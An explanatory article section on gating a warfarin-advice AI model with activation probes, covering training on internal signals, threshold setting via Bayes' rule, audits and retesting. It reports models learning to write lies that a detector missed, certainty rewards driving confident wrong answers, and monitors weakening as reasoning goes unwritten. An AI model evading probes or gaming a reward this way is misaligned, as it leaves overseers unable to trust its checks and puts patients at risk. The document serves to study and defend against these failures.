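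*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared training on probes with training on a text classifier. Gemma 3 1B wrote five replies to each toxic comment and was trained with DPO to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. The base model's replies were toxic 23% of the time.

| What chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of probes fitted afterwards |
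|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier reduced toxicity the most but left it hardest to detect from activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score makes the model more likely to keep the features the probe uses. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and a single training run per method, so differences of a few points are within the noise, and the AUROC pattern needs to be replicated.

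Adding a probe's score as a penalty during ordinary training on toxic comments hardly helped. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. Research on evading monitors confirms that optimisation can make a monitor's reading stop matching the behavior it is meant to track.

### Training to raise a competence signal

A release gate's score would push training in the opposite direction, towards a high reading. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, report what can happen. They trained small models on maths problems with an existing method, Intuitor, that rewards a model only for being certain. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p_v the probability that the model gives to token v, its certainty at one position is

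certainty = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · p_v)

The reward is the model's certainty about each token, averaged over the whole response. Certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few. The reward comes from the model's output probabilities, not from a feature, but it plays the same role as a gate score because people take certainty as a sign of competence.

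Accuracy first improved in all three models tested, then deteriorated. In Qwen3 1.7B, certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero.

In one problem, the checkpoints had to find the sum of the proper divisors of 284, then the sum of the proper divisors of the result. An early checkpoint answered correctly. The final one wrote 2 × 142 = 284 but left 142 off its list of divisors and got the wrong answer, with higher certainty (101.6 versus 93.7). Its response was also long enough to exceed the length limit in the main tests, so truncated answers may explain part of the fall to zero.

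Lu and colleagues use a constructed example to show why early gains can mislead. A model can answer in three ways, and training multiplies their starting odds by 1, e^θ and e^2θ, where θ grows as training continues:

| Stage | Uncertain and wrong | Fairly certain and right | Very certain and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (θ = 0) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Peak accuracy (θ = 2.19) | 24% | 52% | 24% |
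| Later (θ = 5) | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

In the example, rewarding certainty at first leads the model to replace vague wrong answers with right ones, but later leads it to replace right answers with confident wrong ones. A developer who checked accuracy only in the first half of training would conclude that the reward was working. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it explains the real models' behavior.

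Weakening the reward didn't stop accuracy from falling. It fell from 72.7% to 15.1% when the researchers randomly discarded 40% of the responses in each batch, and from 75.9% to 6.1% when they rewarded only the two most certain of eight responses.

Their own method uses certainty more selectively. It sorts each response's tokens from most to least certain and compares responses in ten windows across that ranking. A response beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the other responses. High certainty in a few places therefore can't make up for uncertainty elsewhere.

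With this reward, Qwen3 1.7B's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 45.3% by the end of training. The best Intuitor checkpoint reached 43.5%, but finding it required a set of problems with known answers. The new method also outperformed training on the correct answers (43.8%), which suggests that part of its gain came from something other than tracking correctness. For example, it ignored all responses under 550 tokens, so it may have encouraged the model to write out more of its reasoning. Training lasted only 115 steps, and the final checkpoint already scored slightly below the best one.

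The interpretability company Goodfire tested internal signals more directly. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had resolved the problem, and Gemma received a high reward when the estimate was high.

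The full system reduced false claims by 58%:

- 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

The 58% figure includes the effect of choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections. The untrained model achieved roughly 30% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so training accounts for only part of the 58%. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on its own, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. The reward probes also remained useful for selecting good corrections when applied to the trained model's activations.

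Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any mistake it made consistently would count as success. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

Fixed probes worked here but failed to reduce harmfulness in the other experiment, likely because the two sets of probes read activations from different models. The harmfulness probes read the model being trained, so training could change its activations without changing what it wrote. The Goodfire probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so their scores could change only if the text changed.

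But a frozen copy isn't enough on its own. Cundy and Gleave's labels also came from a detector built on the original model, and some of their models still learned to write lies that the detector missed. Goodfire's reward had two further safeguards. The original model also judged whether each correction was readable and on topic, and a low score on any part made the total reward low.

None of these experiments trained a model to raise the activation of a concept feature such as "drug interaction". Such a feature would probably be a worse reward than Goodfire's probes, which were at least trained on graded corrections.

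### Keeping some detectors out of training

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on internal signals at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The main worry is that developers need interpretability tools as a final test, and training on internals could make that test unreliable. If a model behaves badly after training only on its outputs, its internals may still reveal the problem. If developers have also trained on the internals, a clean reading could mean that the model is safe or that training has hidden the evidence.

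Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the question in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He points out that all training relies on imperfect measures, and that internals might reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test.

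A reader replied that this depends on having a detector that training hasn't affected, and that companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it hides problems. Nanda answered that many detectors could be built from a model's internals, so non-linear probes might still work after linear ones break. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the critics' case against using the straightforward version on language models. It still defends the research, because human brains seem to do something similar when the mere belief that a distant friend is happy feels rewarding.

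Nanda expects that training on a probe would work better if the probe were repeatedly refitted, but that this would eventually leave a model nobody can probe. He thinks someone could probably fit a new probe after training on a fixed one. Experiments with continuously updated probes support him on effectiveness but found no significant loss of detectability. They don't settle the matter, because the training was fairly short and the penalty for drifting limited how far the models could change.

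Keeping a detector out of training is sensible, and Cundy and Gleave recommend it even when everything else looks favourable. But it doesn't guarantee that the detector stays accurate. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, the probes lost the most accuracy when training used a text classifier and no probes. A second detector also adds little if it fails on the same answers as the first. For example, two probes that both respond to jargon would give passing scores to the same wrong drafts.

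Training on a score can still be worthwhile if it improves the model more than it damages the test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum post, makes this point with Bayes' rule. Applied to a release gate, the rule is

odds that a released answer is right = odds that a draft is right × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

In the earlier example, 80% of drafts are right, and the gate passes 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. The odds that a released answer is right are therefore 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If training on the score leaves a gate that passes 95% of right drafts and 80% of wrong ones, the model would need to get about 93% of drafts right to keep released answers 94% right. That would be a better product, since it would also answer more questions. But the gate would stop only a fifth of the wrong drafts, and its score would no longer be strong evidence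 of whether the model had really improved.

### Applying this to the drug gate

The warfarin assistant's builder already has drafts graded by pharmacists. Training on those grades is safer than training on a score that approximates them, and the builder can then leave the gate's score out of the training objective.

To keep gate scores out of training, a developer who trains on patients' ratings should include a random sample of withheld drafts graded by pharmacists, so that correct drafts can earn a reward without passing the gate. The developer should also compare versions of the assistant by graded accuracy, not release rate. When testing for false releases, the developer should leave retries switched on and count questions, not drafts.

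Grading enough drafts may be too expensive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for 300 training steps and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. A builder in this position could use a probe trained on graded drafts as part of the reward, with these precautions:

1. Read the score from a frozen copy of the original model, and penalise large changes in the assistant's behavior.
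2. Set aside a second detector, built from different graded drafts and preferably a different kind of signal, such as a check against an interaction database. Don't use it to choose checkpoints or prompts, because that would also select for drafts that pass it.
3. Before training, check how many of the gate's false releases the second detector catches. If it catches few, it is too similar to the first.
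4. At regular intervals, have pharmacists grade 100 new drafts whose scores fall in one narrow band just above the threshold.

The last check measures how much competence a given reading implies, the relationship described by the A = C + S model. If 95 of 100 drafts with that reading were right before training and only 80 are right now, the score has become much weaker evidence of competence, even if the assistant's average score and release rate have gone up. The builder should then stop using the score as a reward and rebuild the gate with drafts from the new version of the assistant.

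## Setting the threshold and auditing released answers

The builder learns two pass rates from testing: the share of right answers that clear the threshold and the share of wrong answers that do. The figure that matters to patients is the share of released answers that are wrong, which depends on both pass rates and on how often the model is right before the gate is applied.

### From pass rates to released errors

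Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The gate passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it releases 690 answers, of which 8.7% are wrong. That share would rise if technical wording lifted the pass rate of wrong answers to 60%, or if patients started asking harder questions and the assistant got only 300 right.

| Situation | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Total | Share of releases that are wrong |
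|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 630 | 60 | 690 | 8.7% |
| Technical wording lifts wrong answers | 630 | 180 | 810 | 22.2% |
| Only 300 of 1,000 answers are right | 270 | 140 | 410 | 34.1% |

On harder questions, the gate separates correct answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, but a third of the answers it releases are wrong.

Bayes' rule, which also governed the trade-off in training on the score, accounts for all three results. The gate multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio of a pass, meaning the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones:

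- Original: 700/300 × 0.9/0.2 = 2.33 × 4.5 = 10.5. There are 10.5 right releases for each wrong one, so 1 in 11.5 is wrong.
- Technical wording: 2.33 × 0.9/0.6 = 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, so 1 in 4.5 is wrong.
- Harder questions: 300/700 × 4.5 = 1.93, so 1 in 2.93 is wrong.

Wording lowers the likelihood ratio, and harder questions lower the starting odds. If the likelihood ratio were 1, a pass would carry no information, and the gate would only reduce the number of answers released.

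The builder can also work backwards from a target error rate. If at most 1% of released answers may be wrong, the odds that a released answer is right must be at least 99 to 1. The table shows how a gate that passes 90% of right answers must perform to meet that target.

| Share of drafts that are right | Likelihood ratio needed | Wrong answers the gate may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 231 | 0.4% |
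| 70% | 42 | 2.1% |
| 95% | 5.2 | 17% |

A model that is right 30% of the time therefore needs an extraordinarily good gate, while a mediocre one is nearly good enough for a model that is right 95% of the time. This is a problem for the usual argument for gates, which is that they make weak models safe to use.

Questions with better starting odds can also have lower likelihood ratios. In Cheang and colleagues' questions, the model was much more accurate about popular people, but a gate that detected recall perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of only 3.4 for the most popular, compared with about 95 for the least popular. Wrong answers would make up roughly 17% of releases about the least popular people and 21% about the most popular, though the published percentages are rounded and the 17% could be anything from 8% to 25%. So a gate isn't necessarily safer on common drugs just because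 the model answers questions about them more accurately.

### When several features count as one

Requiring several features seems like an easy way to get a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose the release rule needs "drug interaction", "dosage" and "patient history" to be active, and each one is active on 20% of wrong drafts. If the three are independent among wrong drafts, the share that passes all of them is

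0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If a single cue, such as the style of a clinical note, activates all three, the same 20% of wrong drafts pass every condition and the rate stays at 20%.

Extra conditions also cost right answers. If each feature is active on 90% of right drafts, independently, only 73% of right drafts pass all three. In the original example, here is what the combined rule would release:

| How the features behave | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of releases that are wrong |
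|---|---|---|---|
| One feature only | 630 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Three, independent | 510 | 2.4 | 0.5% |
| Three, with one cue behind all the false passes | 510 | 60 | 10.5% |

With a shared cue, the stricter-looking rule is slightly worse than the single feature because it withholds 120 more correct answers without blocking any additional wrong ones.

Real features probably fall somewhere in between, but the shared cue still limits how many wrong drafts the combined rule can block. Suppose the clinical style appears in 15% of wrong drafts and always activates all three features, and other causes raise each feature's activation rate on wrong drafts to 20%. The combined rule then passes at least 15% of wrong drafts, and adding more features that the style always activates would not lower that minimum.

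The builder can measure the overlap directly by counting how many of the wrong drafts that pass the first condition also pass the second. With 300 wrong drafts, about 60 pass the first. If about 12 of those also pass the second, the two conditions look independent. If 54 do, the second condition stops only a tenth of the 60. The count must include only wrong drafts. Two good features will agree on most drafts because both respond to correct answers, so a correlation over all drafts is weak evidence of whether they fail together.

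### Choosing the threshold

A released error rate of 8.7% is an average over all drafts above the threshold, and the drafts that barely pass are wrong much more often. Suppose the scores of right and wrong drafts follow bell curves of equal width, and the gate passes 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. At the threshold, the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the right-answer curve divided by the height of the wrong-answer curve, is 0.63. Multiplying it by 2.33, the odds that a draft is right before the gate is applied, gives odds of 1.46, so about 41% of the drafts that score exactly at the threshold are wrong.

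Whether to release those drafts depends on what the two errors cost. If p is the chance that a draft is wrong, L the cost of releasing a wrong answer and c the cost of sending a draft to a pharmacist, then releasing it is the cheaper choice when

p × L < c

If a false release is 100 times as bad as sending a draft to a pharmacist for review, the gate should release a draft only when its chance of being wrong is below 1%. This is stricter than allowing up to 1% of all releases to be wrong, because an average limit lets drafts with a risk well below 1% offset drafts with a risk above it.

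| Rule | Right drafts passed | Wrong drafts passed | Releases that are wrong | Wrong among drafts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90% | 20% | 8.7% | 41% |
| At most 1% of releases wrong | 42% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| At most 1% risk for each draft | 24% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The strictest rule sends more than four-fifths of all drafts to a pharmacist, and a hospital might reasonably decide that the gate isn't worth running. The formula also assumes that the pharmacist is always right and that waiting never harms the patient, neither of which is quite true.

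Risk-coverage curves show this trade-off for every possible threshold, but only for the drafts in the test. The choice of drafts can matter more than the choice of rule. In the invented four-cell test, wrong drafts averaged 0.30 in plain wording and 0.62 in technical wording, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the builder sets the threshold so that 1% of wrong drafts pass, using only one of the two styles to set it:

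| Wrong drafts used to set the threshold | Threshold | Right, plain: passed | Right, technical: passed | Wrong, plain: passed | Wrong, technical: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.53 | 57% | 99.9% | 1% | 81% |
| Technical | 0.85 | 0.1% | 49% | Almost none | 1% |

A threshold based on easy wrong drafts seems to work very well until the assistant writes a fluent wrong draft. Basing it on difficult wrong drafts blocks them as intended, but also holds back half of the correct technical answers and nearly all of the correct plain answers. The builder learns this only by testing on difficult cases, and then has to improve the signal.

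The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a similar dependence in monitors that watch AI agents for harmful actions. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of harmful test cases, depending on how the testers generated them.

For the drug gate, the difficult set should contain wrong drafts that discuss common drug pairs, use confident clinical prose, follow a reminder to consider interactions, or come from late in long conversations. The builder should set the threshold by whichever of these groups passes most often, because an average would depend on how many drafts of each type the builder collected.

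### What a clean test proves

Suppose the gate releases none of 300 difficult wrong drafts. If its true release rate for such drafts were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so a gate that releases 1 in 100 such drafts would still release none in about one test in twenty. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 1%.

The general version, called the rule of three, is that after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 wrong drafts with no false releases. One false release among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

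A gate that passes 1% of wrong drafts may be acceptable. If 70% of drafts are right and the gate passes 90% of those, about 0.5% of released answers would be wrong. But if a service handles 10,000 questions a day and the model gets 3,000 wrong, 30 wrong answers would reach patients each day, even after a test with no failures.

Three things can make the real limit higher than 3/n, and one is repetition. If the 300 drafts are ten versions of the answer to each of 30 questions, and the versions of an answer pass or fail together, then the test has only 30 independent cases and the limit is about 10%.

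Another is selection. Suppose the builder tries 20 candidate gates, each with a true pass rate of 1%, and keeps one that releases none of the 300. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks clean is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ = 63%

If the builder fixed the score in advance, the same wrong drafts can be used to set the threshold and to estimate how often wrong drafts pass. With the threshold just above the highest score among 300 wrong drafts, the 95% upper limit on that rate is still about 1%. If the builder also used those drafts to choose the layer or the feature, the rate must be estimated on a fresh set.

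Finally, the bound applies only to wrong drafts like the ones in the test. If the test contained nothing about children's doses, the bound sets no limit on wrong answers about them.

All of this takes more work when the model is good, because wrong drafts are rarer. Finding 300 of them means grading about 1,000 drafts if the model is right 70% of the time, and about 6,000 if it is right 95% of the time. The builder could grade fewer drafts by looking for questions the model often gets wrong, but then has to report that the wrong drafts came from a search, since they may be easier or harder for the gate to catch than other wrong drafts.

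### Auditing both sides of the gate

Nothing flags the wrong answers that pass the gate, and patients rarely know enough to report them. So after launch, someone has to grade a random sample of released answers, whatever their scores.

OpenAI uses a comparable arrangement to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system meant to catch unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to intervene. Activation probes are the bottom layer. The layers above them are, in order, a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a human response. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* notes that probes cost orders of magnitude less to run than classifiers built from language models. They suit the bottom layer because a company can afford to run them on everything.

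But if the probes in a layered system miss something, the layers above never receive it, and their records won't show the miss. OpenAI therefore also examines a random sample of unflagged activity and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Its probes look for signs of trouble, so the activity that normally goes unexamined has low scores, whereas in a release gate the unexamined answers are those with high scores, which have already gone to patients.

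The builder should audit held answers too, because released answers alone can't show why errors have increased. Here is what a grader would find in each of the three situations from the original example:

| Situation | Wrong among released answers | Right among held answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7% | 23% |
| Technical wording lifts wrong answers | 22.2% | 37% |
| Only 300 of 1,000 answers are right | 34.1% | 5% |

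More released answers are wrong both when wording has weakened the gate and when the questions have become harder. Checking the held answers helps distinguish the two, because the share of them that are right rises in the first case and falls in the second. A weakened gate needs a better signal, while harder questions call for a higher threshold or a better model.

With both audits, the builder can estimate the gate's pass rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose the gate released 690 answers and held 310, and pharmacists graded 100 of each, finding 9 wrong among the released and 23 right among the held. Then about 62 of the released answers were wrong and 628 right, while about 71 of the held answers were right and 239 wrong. The gate therefore passes about 62/301, or 21%, of wrong answers and 628/699, or 90%, of right ones. These estimates are rough, because 9 errors in 100 is compatible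 with a true rate from about 4% to 16%.

A gate with few errors needs larger audits. If 1% of released answers are wrong, an audit of 100 has a 37% chance of finding no errors. With an audit of 300, the builder could raise an alarm at seven or more errors. The alarm would go off in about 3% of audits if the error rate stayed at 1%, and in about 79% if it had risen to 3%.

Drafts that only just pass are the riskiest, so it makes sense to grade more of them, as long as the builder corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. If pharmacists grade one in ten drafts near the threshold and one in a hundred of the rest, each error they find near the threshold counts as ten, and each error they find elsewhere counts as a hundred.

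Graders miss errors as well. To estimate how often one of its monitors missed models cheating in tests, AISI used cases that people had identified by hand, and it treats the number of detected attempts as a lower bound. The drug gate's builder could mix drafts with known errors into the pile. If pharmacists catch three-quarters of the known errors and find 6 errors among the ordinary drafts, the true number in the ordinary drafts is probably nearer 8.

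In the warfarin example, a pharmacist already answers the held questions and could grade the assistant's draft before writing each answer. This would add little work, but a pharmacist who knows that the gate held a draft will be looking for a mistake. The pharmacist should therefore receive released and held drafts mixed together, with nothing to show which is which.

### Checking the answer itself

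An activation score is indirect evidence about an answer. For many drug questions, a system can check the answer more directly before releasing it.

Retrieval is the obvious way to check drug interactions. The system extracts the pair of drugs and the draft's conclusion, looks up the pair in a reference, and holds the draft if its conclusion disagrees with the reference. This catches the fluent draft that calls warfarin and ibuprofen safe together, however high its score. It fails when the program misclassifies "not usually recommended" as approval or when the reference lacks the pair, so drafts it can't match should also go to a pharmacist.

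Calculation can check doses. If the reference dose is 10 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 20 mg per millilitre, a 14 kg child needs 140 mg, or 7 ml. A few lines of code can compare that with the draft. The program has to take the per-kilogram dose from the reference, because if it uses the draft's figure, it will only confirm that the model did the arithmetic correctly.

An independent reviewer, either a person or a different model, can assess what the other checks leave out, such as whether the advice suits this patient. How much a reviewer helps depends on which errors it catches. In the original example, 630 right and 60 wrong answers pass the gate. If a reviewer stops 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, the share of released answers that are wrong falls from 8.7% to 3.9%. If the jargon that got wrong answers through the gate also reassures the reviewer, who then stops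 only 20% of them, the share falls only to 7.4%. The builder should therefore measure the reviewer's catch rate on wrong drafts that passed the gate rather than on wrong drafts in general.

Reading the assistant's written reasoning as well can help the reviewer, but models increasingly solve problems without writing any. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to an account of AISI's tests in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A reviewer who relies on the working could have less and less to read, but whether a dose is correct doesn't depend on the model showing its working.

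### Retesting after each update

A feature or probe is specific to the model it came from. New weights can change what a direction in the activations responds to, so the old threshold may let through different drafts. Changing the standing instructions, the SAE or the range of questions can also change which drafts pass, even if the model stays the same.

Broader evidence on monitoring also gives reason not to assume that a check will keep working from one model to the next. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It includes plain mistakes among the things monitoring should catch, and warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. In its tests of new models before release, AISI has tracked the properties that make models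 monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is mainly about one AI system reviewing another's actions and written reasoning, whereas a release gate reads activations, so these results don't transfer directly. They are a reason to retest the drug gate, but not a basis for predicting the outcome.

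In a sensible retest, the builder first runs the old graded drafts through the new version as finished text, to see how far their scores have moved. The builder then has the new version write its own drafts and gets those graded, because it will make different mistakes from the old one. During the retest, pharmacists can handle the questions while the gate runs in the background and records which answers it would release.

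OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) takes a similar view of the broader problem of whether models behave as their developers intend. It combines fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures, and it discusses the limits of each.

The retest should report the gate's likelihood ratio as well as the released error rate, because improvements in the model's drafts can lower the error rate even when the gate gets worse. Suppose an update raises the share of correct drafts from 70% to 90% while the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5. The share of released answers that are wrong falls from 8.7% to 6.9%. With the old likelihood ratio, it would have fallen to 2.4%.

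### Signs that the gate is failing

Between audits, the release rate is the cheapest thing to watch. With the original pass rates, a model that is right on a share p of drafts has a release rate of

R = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

At 70% accuracy, the release rate R is 69%. If R rises to 81%, either accuracy has risen to 87% or the gate has become easier to pass. Grading a few hundred drafts will show which happened. If accuracy is still around 70%, the extra releases are mostly wrong answers, as they were when technical wording raised the scores.

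| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate rises while graded accuracy stays flat | Something other than correctness has lifted the scores | The pass rate of wrong drafts, by style and by prompt |
| Release rate falls sharply | Harder questions, or a shift in the activations | Accuracy on new questions, and the old drafts' scores |
| Many drafts score just above the threshold | Retries, or training on the score | Accuracy in that band, compared with before launch |
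| More right answers in plain wording among the held ones | The score follows vocabulary | The four-cell test, on new drafts |
| Release rate rises with the length of the conversation | The score drifts | The same draft as the first reply and the twentieth |
| The database check rejects more of the released drafts | The gate's likelihood ratio has fallen, or accuracy has | Audits of both released and held answers |

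Almost any of these could have an innocent explanation, and a team under pressure to answer more questions will tend to find one. So the builder should decide before launch which result will stop the gate from releasing answers. For example, seven wrong answers in an audit of 300 released answers could send every question to a pharmacist until someone has found the cause and the gate has passed a new test.
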